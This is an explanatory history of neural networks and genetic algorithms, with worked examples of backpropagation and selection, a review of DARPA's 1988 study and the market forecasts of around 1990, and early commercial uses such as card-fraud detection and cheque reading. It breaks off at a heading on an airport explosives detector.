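# Neural networks and genetic algorithms: early forecasts of their rise and when they came into wide use

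## How neural networks and genetic algorithms learn, and what counts as widespread use

Neural networks and genetic algorithms let a computer program improve from examples or by trial and error, so that no programmer has to work out all its instructions. Neural networks take their basic idea from the brain, and genetic algorithms take theirs from evolution. Around 1990, scientists, government agencies and market researchers expected the two methods to come into wide use at about the same time. Only neural networks did, decades later and on a far larger scale than most of the forecasters had expected. The Nobel Committee for Physics wrote in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that neural networks underlie almost everything people do with computers. Genetic algorithms remained a specialist's tool. This difference is partly due to how the two methods work,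 and its size depends on how wide use is defined.

### Neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and turns the sum into an output. In the oldest kind of unit, the output is on if the sum reaches a threshold and off otherwise. With two inputs of weight one and a threshold of two, the unit is on only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of one, it is on when at least one input is on, as Naomi Freundlich explained in a 1989 magazine article that Popular Science has since republished as *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*.

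No choice of weights and threshold lets one such unit compute "exclusive or", which means turning on when exactly one of two inputs is on and staying off otherwise. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves this. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) shows a network with one such extra unit, which turns on only when both inputs are on and then cancels their effect on the output through a weight of −2. Units that are neither input nor output are called hidden units. They usually sit in layers, and deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers.

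Nobody could choose the weights of a large network by hand, so the program finds them from examples. The weights start out random. The program feeds in an example together with its right answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that shrinks the error. This is gradient descent. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, because with an on-off threshold a small change in a weight usually has no effect at all, and so gives no hint of which way to go. Rumelhart and his co-authors mostly used the S-shaped logistic function, which turns a sum *s* into an output *o* between 0 and 1:

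*o* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Take one unit with inputs of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.4. (The threshold, which the program adjusts in the same way, is left at zero here.) The sum is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0, and the output is therefore 0.5. Suppose the right answer, the target *t*, is 1. The first step is to compute an error signal:

*δ* = (*t* − *o*) × *o* × (1 − *o*) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

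Each weight then changes by *δ* times the input on that connection times a learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.8, the first weight rises by 0.8 × 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.1, to 0.3. The second rises by 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.05, to −0.35. With the same inputs, the sum is now 0.125 and the output is 0.53. The output is still wrong, but slightly less so, and the weight on the larger input has changed more.

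The examples supply a target for an output unit but not for a hidden unit. Backpropagation therefore works backward from the output, calculating a hidden unit's error signal from those of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those signals by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own *o* × (1 − *o*). If the input of 0.5 in the example came from a hidden unit, that unit's error signal would be 0.25 × 0.125 × (−0.4) = −0.0125. The signal is negative because the unit was holding the output down through a negative weight, so it should be less active next time. Backpropagation then repeats the calculation for each earlier layer, back to the inputs. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass, so a single example yields a correction for every weight with a modest amount of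 computation, however many weights there are.

Small downhill steps may not end at the best set of weights, since the error may have several valleys. This hardly mattered in the tasks that Rumelhart and his co-authors tried, but networks with many densely connected layers stayed hard to train until the 2000s. The showpiece of the period was NETtalk, a simulated network of 300 units and more than 10,000 connections, which the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski trained to pronounce English text. Freundlich heard a recording that began as babble and turned into words. According to Popular Science, NETtalk trained on 1,000 words and within a week had a dictionary of 20,000, so most of its pronunciations were for words outside the training set.

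### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each a string of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. It doesn't use slopes and needs only a way to score each string. The score is called the string's fitness. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Melanie Mitchell (1995) gives the example of a robot that must find its way to an exit. Two bits can stand for each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a route of 100 moves. A route is fitter the closer it brings the robot to the exit.

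The program breeds each new population from the previous one. In selection, it picks parents at random, with odds that favour the fitter strings. In crossover, it cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces to make two offspring. Mutation flips an occasional bit. When the new population is full, it replaces the old one and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

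Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) works through one generation with four strings of eight bits. A string's fitness is the number of 1s it contains, which averages 3 at the start. The expected number of times a string is selected as a parent is its fitness divided by that average.

| String | Bits | Fitness | Expected picks | Actual picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
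| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |

The selection depends on chance, and here C, the worst string, is chosen and A is not. B pairs with D, and they cross over after the first bit to give 10110100 and 01101110. B also pairs with C, but they happen not to cross over, so both are copied unchanged. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copy of B. Two flips among 32 bits would be very unlikely at Mitchell's mutation rate of one bit in a thousand, but they are included for illustration. The new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with fitnesses of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, although B, the best string in the old population, has been lost.

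*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching page that follows an example of David Goldberg's, shows more clearly what crossover contributes. The strings are five-bit numbers, and fitness is the square of the number. In the first round, 11000 (24) crosses with 10011 (19) to produce 11011 (27), which beats both parents, and the average fitness rises from 293 to 439. In the next round, the only string with a 1 in the middle position is, by chance, not selected. Crossover can then no longer reach the best answer, 11111, because no parent has a 1 in that position to pass on. Only mutation can restore it. In *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 article for Scientific American, their inventor John Holland treated mutation as insurance against a uniform population and relied mainly on mating for the search.

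This reliance on mating set Holland's method apart within evolutionary search, the wider family of methods based on variation and selection. Ingo Rechenberg's evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, at first used one parent and one mutated offspring, and only later added crossover. Mitchell noted that by the mid-1990s researchers were using "genetic algorithm" for methods very far from Holland's original conception, so a forecast or survey that counts genetic algorithms may include such methods.

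### What each method learns, and what people still write

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights and can apply it to new cases, as NETtalk did with unfamiliar words. A genetic algorithm is primarily a search method. If an engineer uses one to find a good circuit layout, the result is the layout itself, with nothing to apply to new cases. It becomes a learning method in the fuller sense when the strings encode rules for handling future cases. The chapter *Genetic Algorithms* in Tom Mitchell's machine-learning textbook takes this view, treating each string as a hypothesis whose fitness might be the share of training examples it classifies correctly.

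Fitness can also be measured by success in a contest, without any right answers to compare against. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to breed strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each string listed the move to make after every possible sequence of the last three rounds, and its fitness was its average score. According to Holland, the program soon arrived at "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, and later at a strategy that also exploited opponents who put up with defection. This kind of score is a single number for the whole string, whereas backpropagation gives every weight its own correction. That is a large part of why genetic algorithms cope less well as problems grow.

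Both methods differed from the expert system, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, which applies rules written by people. Its developers observe a specialist at work, such as a doctor or engineer, and turn the specialist's knowledge into "if this, then that" rules. The program can handle only what its rules cover, and someone has to revise them when the task changes.

In its *Neural Network Study*, DARPA (1989), the US Defense Department's research agency, compared neural networks with conventional programming, using the example of a vision system that must find a cat in a backyard. With conventional methods, people analyse the images, devise a procedure and program it, and they start over if the target changes to a mouse. A neural network could instead train on the new target. The study's participants were not sure this would save effort, because too little was known about how training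 time would grow on large, real problems, and designing the network might take as much effort as devising the procedure. A genetic algorithm also requires human work, since somebody must decide how to encode a solution as a string and what counts as fitness.

By 1995, according to Mitchell, many AI researchers believed that the rules behind intelligence were too complex to write from the top down, and looked to neural networks and evolutionary computation to build intelligence from the bottom up. This shared approach probably helped forecasters think of the two as a pair.

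Sales literature often grouped fuzzy logic with neural networks and genetic algorithms. Lotfi Zadeh introduced its central idea, the fuzzy set, in 1965. Fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "the room is warm" to be true to a degree, such as 0.7, rather than only true or false. A fan controller can then blend its rule for warm rooms with its rule for cool ones and change speed gradually. In basic fuzzy systems, people write the rules and the system does not learn, so these systems are closer to expert systems than to neural networks.

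### The history before 1987

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described threshold units as a model of nerve cells in 1943, and Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, proposed a machine that would store what it learned in its connections and not as recorded images. His perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of what such machines cannot do, including "exclusive or", and funding for neural networks dried up. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that Minsky and Papert knew a hidden layer removes this limit, although the book is popularly said to have refuted neural networks as such. Researchers lacked a dependable rule for training a hidden layer, even though one, backpropagation, already existed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces its efficient form to a 1970 master's thesis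 by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks, and its first application to them to work by Paul Werbos in 1981. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the method back further, to control theory in the early 1960s, and lists David Parker among those who reinvented it, in 1985. Backpropagation became famous in 1986 through a chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams and their short paper in Nature, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). The Nobel Committee for Physics also calls their scheme a reinvention, and gives them more credit for demonstrating that networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one. Holland developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and set out its theory in 1975 in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

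### Four measures of widespread use

Whether a forecast of "widespread use" came true, and when, depends on the measure. Four are useful here.

First paid use is the date when a customer first pays for the method to do regular work, outside research and trials. It is usually the earliest of the four, and it shows only that the method was good enough for at least one customer.

One measure of widespread use is annual sales of products that rely on neural networks or genetic algorithms. Market researchers favour this measure because companies report revenue. It misses programs that firms write for their own use or give away, and it can include products that are sold under a fashionable label but make little or no use of either method.

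A method's share is the fraction of a task, or of computing as a whole, that it carries out. This share depends on the denominator, since a method may do nearly all of one narrow task and still do only a tiny fraction of the world's computing.

Measuring use by the number of people who use the method requires deciding whether to count indirect users. From the mid-1990s, several American banks used a neural network to read handwritten digits on cheques, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics. The banks' customers were in some sense users of neural networks, though probably few of them knew it.

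A hypothetical device that taps a melon and judges its ripeness from the sound illustrates how far apart the dates can be.

| Measure | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| First paid use | A packing house buys the first machine | 1990 |
| Sales | Yearly sales pass $100 million | 2001 |
| Share of the task | Machines test more than half of all melons sold | 2009 |
| People using it | One adult in ten has the tester on a phone | 2023 |

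Suppose somebody predicted in 1988 that melon testers would be in wide use by 2003. The prediction was right if wide use is judged by first paid use or by sales, but six years too early if judged by share of the task, and twenty years too early if judged by number of users. The dates also depend on the thresholds. If the sales threshold had been a billion dollars, that date might have moved by a decade. The measures can also be met in a different order. If the inventor had started with a free phone app, millions of people might have used the tester before anybody sold one. And if the task is testing all fruit, not only melons, the machines may never do half of it.

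## What was forecast for neural networks between 1987 and 1995

Few forecasters of neural networks between 1987 and 1995 defined what would count as wide use. DARPA's advisers projected hardware speeds and listed tasks the hardware might suit, while market researchers projected sales. Neither group estimated the number of future users or neural networks' share of the world's computing. Most of the forecasts that gave a date were for four to ten years ahead.

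### The DARPA study

After Minsky and Papert's critique, DARPA had largely dropped neural networks in favour of programs that manipulate symbols and rules. By the summer of 1987, a San Diego conference on neural networks had drawn about 2,000 people, Japan and several European countries were starting their own programmes, and a few new companies had raised venture capital. Jasper Lupo, of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, asked a group of advisers to outline an initiative. DARPA called for position papers at their suggestion and received almost 300. People disagreed about whether neural networks were the start of a new era in computers or old ideas in new packaging, so Lupo commissioned a national study.

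Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, ran the study from October 1987 to February 1988. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had worked on trainable one-layer networks since about 1959, directed the study. Five panels examined the state of the field, the theory, the tools for simulating networks, the applications and the prospects for special hardware. A sixth drafted a plan for DARPA. The participants met almost daily and heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky titled "Progress in Neural Networks?"

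The physicist Richard Feynman, who died before the study ended, asked the participants three questions, which they repeated throughout: What good are neural networks? How do you know that? What other techniques achieve the same objectives, and how well do they work?

The third question was awkward because the best demonstrations more often showed neural networks matching other methods than clearly beating them. Sejnowski had trained a network to tell the sonar echo of an undersea rock from that of a cylinder. After about 30,000 trials on 104 echoes, it classified 90% of another 104 correctly, which compared favourably with human operators and conventional classifiers. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory had trained a network to recognise ten vowels spoken by 67 men, women and children. Its error rate matched that of the best conventional classifier.

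Researchers described 77 applications to the study, but only four had led to systems in the field. A program by the company Nestor assessed loan applications, a one-layer network monitored a production line for fluorescent bulbs, and an Intel product recognised 100 spoken words. The fourth, the adaptive channel equaliser, was a single neuron that stabilised voice signals in virtually all long-distance telephone systems. DARPA considered it perhaps the field's greatest commercial success so far. Neural networks were therefore in paid use before most of the forecasts began, though hardly anyone who forecast a revolution in computing had this form of them in mind.

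Many of the participants had a stake in the field. Widrow had spent much of his career on it, and the panels included people from Nestor and Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, two companies that sold neural networks. Even so, Widrow wrote in his introduction, dated February 1988, that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field and made it controversial among scientists. He attributed this to the subject itself, since people who talk about modelling the brain, or about building computers from brain-like parts, tend to seem sensational even when their work is sound. He thought neural networks still had to prove their worth by solving important, difficult problems better than anything else could.

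Lupo made a bolder forecast in a foreword dated June 1988, giving it as his personal view that neural networks would provide "the next major advance in computing technology". He argued that computing had already matured twice, first in fast numerical work and then in expert systems that processed knowledge. He said intelligent machines still lacked a way to form and organise knowledge, which neural networks seemed to offer. He named no date, so his forecast can be judged for direction but not for timing.

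The study's own overview was more modest. The participants thought it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace either databases or expert systems, and expected them to find a niche alongside both. If the networks realised their full potential, they could be used in machine vision, speech recognition, signal processing and robotics without software written specially for each application. The overview gave no date for this either. The two views show how much informed people disagreed in 1988, since Lupo had sponsored the study and read its findings before he wrote.

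### The projected hardware and the bee

The study gave dates only for its projections about hardware. The participants described a machine by how many connections it could store and how many it could process per second. Processing a connection takes one multiplication and one addition, so the second figure can be used to compare the speeds of a personal computer, a special chip and, with rough biological estimates, an animal. For the human brain, the participants assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. At about 100 signals a second, that gives 10¹⁶ connections per second.

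| System | Connections stored | Connections processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 50 million | 120 million |
| Hardware expected within five or six years | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Human brain | 100 trillion | 10,000 trillion |

At 25,000 connections per second, the personal computer could have run a network the size of NETtalk only two or three times a second, even without training it. The participants put the available tools at roughly 10 million connections per second, a hundredth of their estimate for a fly.

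They expected proposed technology to cover the range up to a trillion connections per second by about 1993 or 1994, a 100,000-fold increase from 10 million, or almost sevenfold every year for six years. They pointed to experimental chips at AT&T, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology, and to an optical network at the aerospace company Northrop. They didn't expect ordinary computers to reach such speeds. They thought single chips might approach a trillion connections per second within a few years, and that engineers could link a thousand or more of them to get enough storage. They expected chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon, to be ready for neural networks within five years, and chips that compute with packets of electric charge to be ready in about three. Optical hardware was the least mature.

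The participants foresaw no major hardware bottleneck over the period, provided that somebody funded a balanced development programme. They warned that without better machines the field would drift "off into the wilderness" again.

Special chips did appear, but the steady improvement of ordinary digital chips superseded them, according to Alspector and Dietterich (2020) in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*. Joshua Alspector had sat on the study's panel on advanced hardware. In a sidebar to the article, the chip designer Dan Hammerstrom estimated that processors had become thousands of times faster between the early 1990s and 2020. The study's participants had hoped for a larger gain in six years than ordinary processors achieved in nearly thirty, though the comparison is loose because the 1988 projection allowed for many chips working together.

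DARPA's best-known forecast of these years compared neural networks with a bee. The chart of animals in its study ran from worms and leeches up to the fly and the bee, with humans far beyond its edge. The overview used the bee as an example of what researchers could not yet rival, but gave no date for matching it. The date comes from press reports. In February 1989 Popular Science reported that DARPA expected a network's electronic neurons to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system in five years, which would allow networks to detect stealth aircraft, monitor battlefields and recognize targets with several kinds of sensor. *Low IQ Computing*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that September, gave the same forecast as a reason not to expect too much, because networks would be many times more sophisticated in five years but would still only approach a bee. The five years ended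 in 1994 if counted from these articles, or in 1993 if counted from the end of the study.

"Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, adding that they can evade, choose routes and choose targets. The hardware projection, however, covered only how many connections a machine could hold and how fast it could process them. A machine could have reached a bee's capacity on schedule and still lacked a bee's abilities, because choosing routes and targets also requires the right weights on those connections. The study gave little reason to think anybody would have found those weights by 1993. Mathematical theories of training existed only for networks with modest numbers of units, whereas researchers wanted millions.

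### The recommended programme and the money

Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reports that in July 1988 the study also suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over the next eight years. *Popular Science* gave the same figure and said the programme would be one of DARPA's largest ever. *Military Funding*, a web page that draws on an essay by Tyler Folsom, puts the figure at $390 million.

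In November 1988 the Pentagon announced that it would spend $33 million over 17 months to determine the potential advantages of neural networks and develop hardware for them. It would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DARPA thus started at about $23 million a year, slightly less than half the recommended average of $50 million, and its firm commitment was about 8% of the recommended total.

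The design of the programme suggests that DARPA took Feynman's third question seriously. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described a two-year scheme of "seed grants" that would focus initially on identifying sonar signals, recognising continuous speech and recognising targets automatically. Much of the money would pay for comparing the speed, accuracy and cost of neural networks with those of Bayesian classifiers, which assign an example to the category that is most probable given the data. DARPA wanted to know whether a long-term investment was wise.

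Alspector and Dietterich reported that neural networks were clearly superior in the evaluations in speech, target recognition and sonar, and that DARPA extended the programme to eight years in all, as the study had recommended. This doesn't show that the programme received $400 million. DARPA's caution in 1988 is therefore better read as a decision to gather evidence in stages than as a rejection of the forecast.

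### Market forecasts

In 1991, Stewart estimated that the market for neural network products would grow from $140 million that year to $1 billion in 1995, an average of about 63% a year. Browne and Yeghiazarian (1993) quoted the estimate in *Neural Networks in Business* as a sign of an explosion of interest.

Market Intelligence Research Corp, a firm in Mountain View, California, put the combined world market for neural networks and fuzzy logic at just over $300 million in 1991 and expected it to grow by almost 65% a year, to nearly $10 billion by 1998. Tech Monitor summarised the firm's report, *Imitating Human Reasoning*, without having received a copy for review.

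The firm also said that the two markets were of roughly equal size in 1991, and that neural networks would grow by 46% a year and fuzzy logic by 76%. Starting each at $150 million gives these sales for 1998:

Neural networks: $150 million × 1.46⁷ ≈ $2.1 billion

Fuzzy logic: $150 million × 1.76⁷ ≈ $7.8 billion

The two figures add up to almost exactly the firm's total, so the firm probably assumed a nearly equal starting point. But they don't fit its account of how the market would develop. According to Tech Monitor, the firm expected fuzzy logic to grow faster until the middle of the decade, when neural networks would "recapture first place". At the stated rates, sales of fuzzy logic would be twice those of neural networks in 1995 and almost four times as large in 1998. Both statements can be true only if neural networks took the lead and lost it again within about three years, which a summary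 would probably have mentioned. Somebody may have swapped the two rates. Neural networks would then reach $7.8 billion in 1998 and the figures would fit the firm's account, but this is a guess.

The forecast growth rates are also strange. The firm expected the combined market to nearly double every year until 1996. Five full doublings from $300 million would bring it to $9.6 billion that year, leaving almost no growth for the last two years. Even at 90% a year, the market would reach $7.4 billion by 1996, and growth would then have to fall abruptly to about 16% a year for the market to end at $10 billion. The firm would presumably have explained such a sudden slowdown if it had expected one.

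The firm also expected finance and industry to take a larger share of neural network sales, defence to take a smaller one, and medical uses to expand. It didn't expect either technology to challenge the leading designs for microprocessors before the turn of the century. It regarded the shortage of highly qualified staff as the main obstacle.

A third forecast comes from a 1992 report by the market research firm Frost and Sullivan, which predicted a world market for neural networks of around 1,000 million ECU in 1996 and annual growth of 45%. The forecast is known through the SIENA project, a survey of the European market that compared its results with the report and received half its budget from the European Commission. The ECU was the accounting currency that preceded the euro. At the project's exchange rate of $1.27 per ECU, the predicted market was about $1.27 billion.

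The three forecasts end in different years, so the table uses their growth rates to compare them for 1995. It assumes that each rate held throughout and that Market Intelligence Research Corp's two markets started at the same size.

| Forecaster | Sales in 1991 | Final forecast | Growth per year | Sales in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | $140 million | $1 billion in 1995 | 63% | $1 billion |
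| Market Intelligence Research Corp | $150 million | $2.1 billion in 1998 | 46% | $0.7 billion |
| Frost and Sullivan | $200 million | $1.27 billion in 1996 | 45% | $0.9 billion |

By this measure, the forecasts are fairly close together. Their agreement makes them look more reliable than they were, because forecasters who extrapolate from the same boom tend to agree whether or not it lasts.

Kappen, Wiegerinck and colleagues, in *Stimulation Initiative for European Neural Applications (SIENA)*, attributed what they called "bizarre predictions of market size" to forecasters who extended the steepest part of an early surge of interest into the future. When a new technology appears, many organisations, mostly large ones, pay for studies and trials to find out what it might mean for them, and small companies spring up to serve them. Once the trials end, the lasting market, which depends on proven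 applications, grows more slowly from a small base. Total sales may stall or even fall during the changeover, and some of the suppliers fail or merge.

Sales around 1990 fit this account. Participants in the DARPA study observed that the start-ups concentrated on systems and software that users could learn from and experiment with. According to Market Intelligence Research Corp, engineering tools and custom applications made up 90% of the combined market for neural networks and fuzzy logic. The firm expected standard software and chips to overtake them, in effect assuming that the experiments would succeed.

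Kappen and his co-authors estimated that the European Union's market was growing by 25 to 30% a year at the end of 1995. If Stewart's $140 million had grown at that rate from 1991, it would have reached about $340 million to $400 million in 1995, less than half of the forecast $1 billion.

### More cautious forecasts

In its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a survey for Congress, the US Commerce Department predicted that neural networks, long neglected, would grow fast over the next decade and "perhaps overtake" expert systems. It estimated the 1993 North American market at $350 million for expert systems and $150 million for neural networks and fuzzy logic combined.

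This forecast was much less demanding than those of the market researchers. If sales of expert systems had stood still, neural networks and fuzzy logic together could have caught up in ten years by growing about 9% a year. If expert systems had grown by 10% a year, the other two would have needed about 20%. Neural networks alone would have needed somewhat more, but still far less than Stewart's 63%. The word "perhaps" weakened the forecast further. But unlike most forecasters, the officials named a competing technology to measure neural networks against.

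The forecast of a $10 billion market already looked doubtful in 1993, two years into the seven it covered. At Market Intelligence Research Corp's growth rates, world sales of neural networks and fuzzy logic should have reached about $780 million that year. The Commerce Department put the whole world market for AI at about $900 million, of which some $600 million was in North America, where neural networks and fuzzy logic made up about $150 million. Even if all AI spending elsewhere had gone on these two technologies, their world sales would have been only $450 million. The gap could be smaller if the firm counted products that the department left out, such as fuzzy controllers in Japanese washing machines.

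Some of the caution came from inside the field. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology had pioneered the design of chips with very large numbers of transistors, and was building chips modelled on the retina and the inner ear. In a 1994 interview with Wired, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he praised neural networks as systems that learn from experience, but said, "We're not going to take over the entire world in five years." He argued that a new technology competing with an entrenched one has to pick tasks where it has a small edge. His was one of the few forecasts from the period to treat ordinary computers as competition that would be hard to displace. Neural networks had not taken over by 1999, when his five years ended.

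In May 1994 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory brought together 93 people from government, industry, universities and federally funded research centres to discuss the next decade. Kemeny and Thakoor (1994), in *A Decade of Neural Networks*, summarised their expectations. Most participants saw four areas of potentially high demand or impact:

- In transport, neural networks might monitor and control car engines from the computer under the bonnet and help to manage traffic.
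- In health care, they would help practitioners to interpret images and other data, though legal risks and the need for regulatory approval would make progress slow.
- In industry, they could have a heavy impact on robotics within ten years, in work such as inspecting products and scheduling production.
- In communication between people and machines, they would recognise handwriting and speech with a large vocabulary.

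Only the item on industrial robotics had a clear date, about 2004. The participants reached these views by discussion in working groups, without modelling costs or adoption. They also reported that neural networks could beat competing methods when properly applied, but that specialists still had to apply them and industry had not yet accepted them as routine.

Fast special hardware was also still a prospect. Anil Thakoor, one of the workshop report's editors, had sat on the same hardware panel as Alspector in 1987. The report describes a cube of stacked chips, attached to an image sensor, that could in principle process more than 10 trillion connections per second, ten times the speed the DARPA study had projected for about 1994. However, its developers still faced major difficulties in learning to train and control it.

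The workshop's participants gave a warning much like the one from 1988, including the fear that the field might "once again drift". The DARPA study's participants had thought that neural networks would fade without better hardware. Those at the workshop thought that the field had already received substantial research money, and that it would now be absorbed into some other approach to computing unless its early applications found a broad market.

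## What neural networks were used for in the 1990s

Companies earned money from neural networks throughout the 1990s, mostly on narrow tasks for which they had thousands of past cases with known answers. Banks used them to catch card fraud and read cheques, and manufacturers used them to control and monitor production. Some of these systems affected hundreds of millions of people, but sales were much smaller than forecast.

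### Card fraud

Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, whose staff had sat on DARPA's panels, became HNC Software. Its founders raised about $500,000 in the mid-1980s and then looked for a use for neural networks. They "stumbled upon" card fraud only in 1992, according to an HNC presentation that Fair Isaac (2002), a credit-scoring company, filed while buying HNC. HNC introduced its fraud detector, Falcon, in September 1992.

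Horan (2014) recalled in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* that counterfeit cards were a growing problem at the time. Card issuers usually closed an account when a customer reported a card lost or stolen, which did not stop fraud committed before the report. Some also flagged transactions with simple rules, for instance when the amount and the number of purchases that day both passed set limits. Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues objected in HNC's patent application of September 1992, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, that such rules use too few variables and miss how they interact. A $400 purchase may be normal for one customer but suspicious for another who has never spent more than $30 at a time.

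Their network therefore compared each transaction with the customer's own habits. The data included the amount and time of the purchase, the type and location of the shop, the customer's remaining credit, and their transactions over the past week. A separate profile summarised the past six months in moving averages. In the version with monthly updates, the latest month counted for one sixth of an established average. If a customer who had averaged $300 a month spent $900, the new average would be 5/6 × $300 + 1/6 × $900 = $400, so the profile adjusted gradually to changes in habits.

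Fraud is rare, so a random sample of accounts would have given the network few examples of it. HNC's engineers instead took every account with known fraud and about ten accounts without fraud for each. They used only the first two days of each fraud, presumably because stopping it then saves the most money.

They trained the network by backpropagation. A network with too many weights can fit the accidents of its training examples and then do badly on new cases, a fault called overfitting. To prevent this, the engineers started with plenty of hidden units and added a penalty for large weights to the error that gradient descent reduces. An existing formula of this kind, which they modified, is

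*C* = Σ (*t* − *o*)² + *λ* Σ *w*² / (*w*₀² + *w*²)

The first sum measures the network's errors, and the second penalizes its weights. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A weight far smaller than *w*₀ adds almost nothing to the second sum, and one far larger adds almost 1. A large weight therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the errors by more than its penalty. The engineers made the penalty stronger near the inputs, where most of the weights are, and weaker near the output, where losing one weight can cut off many others. After training, they deleted the weights that had shrunk almost to zero.

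The trained network gave each transaction a fraud score, and the bank acted on scores above a threshold it chose. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent, roughly the rate Machine Learning Times gives for the early 1990s. A low threshold might catch 60 of the frauds but also flag 99 honest purchases, while a higher one might catch 40 and flag only 20 honest purchases. The better choice depends on how much a missed fraud costs the bank compared with annoying a customer or using an analyst's time.

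The simplest version of the system scored the day's transactions overnight, so it could block only later ones. The real-time version kept all the data it used about a customer in a single record so that it could score a purchase quickly enough, before the bank approved it. HNC's engineers also proposed a second network, trained only on transactions that the first had scored highly, to sort the doubtful cases more accurately.

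Banks could supply unusually good training data because customers who disputed a charge were in effect labelling it. A small group of competing banks also pooled their records for HNC, according to Machine Learning Times.

*EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999) reported that Falcon was monitoring more than 260 million cards by May 1999. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported at about the same time that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon. This was widespread use within seven years, measured by the number of people Falcon affected and by its share of one task.

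It is harder to say how much fraud Falcon prevented. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes a dramatic worldwide fall in fraud losses since 1992. But FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) sells Falcon, and banks have since introduced other safeguards. The contracts are better evidence that Falcon was worth its price. Customers typically paid HNC a monthly fee under agreements of one to seven years, according to HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999), its annual report for 1998.

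### Reading cheques

The cheque readers that AT&T and NCR supplied to American banks used a convolutional network, a design that later became central to image recognition. In an ordinary network, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel of the scanned image, so the network has to learn separately to recognise a vertical stroke at the left, in the middle and at the right. In a convolutional network, each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and a group of units shares one set of weights.

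Take a patch of three by three pixels, where 1 is black and 0 is white, and these weights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Centre | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 2 | −1 |

A vertical stroke through the middle column gives a sum of 6. A horizontal stroke through any row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and an entirely black patch also gives 0. The nine weights therefore detect vertical strokes. Applying them at every position in an image of 20 by 20 pixels takes 18 × 18 = 324 units. If each unit had its own weight for each of the 400 pixels, the layer would need 129,600 weights instead of nine.

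Backpropagation finds these weights by calculating a correction at each position and adding them up, so a stroke in one corner of a training image also helps the network recognise that stroke elsewhere. Other groups of units learn other features, such as slanting strokes or the ends of lines. The next layer reduces the resolution, which makes small shifts in the handwriting matter less, and later layers combine strokes into larger shapes such as loops. The output layer has one unit for each digit from 0 to 9, and the most active unit gives the answer. If the two most active units are almost equal, the machine can pass the cheque to a person.

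A cheque reader also has to find the amount on the cheque and separate digits that touch, so the network was only one part of the product. Joel Davis, guest editor of *Science to Applications* (1995), an issue of the Office of Naval Research's journal devoted to neural networks, wrote that most commercial character-recognition systems likewise combined neural classifiers with more traditional methods. AT&T was also developing character recognition for the US Postal Service, Kemeny and Thakoor reported from the 1994 workshop. In Spain and Portugal, character recognition was by far the main use of neural networks, according to the European survey SIENA.

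### The airport explosives detector

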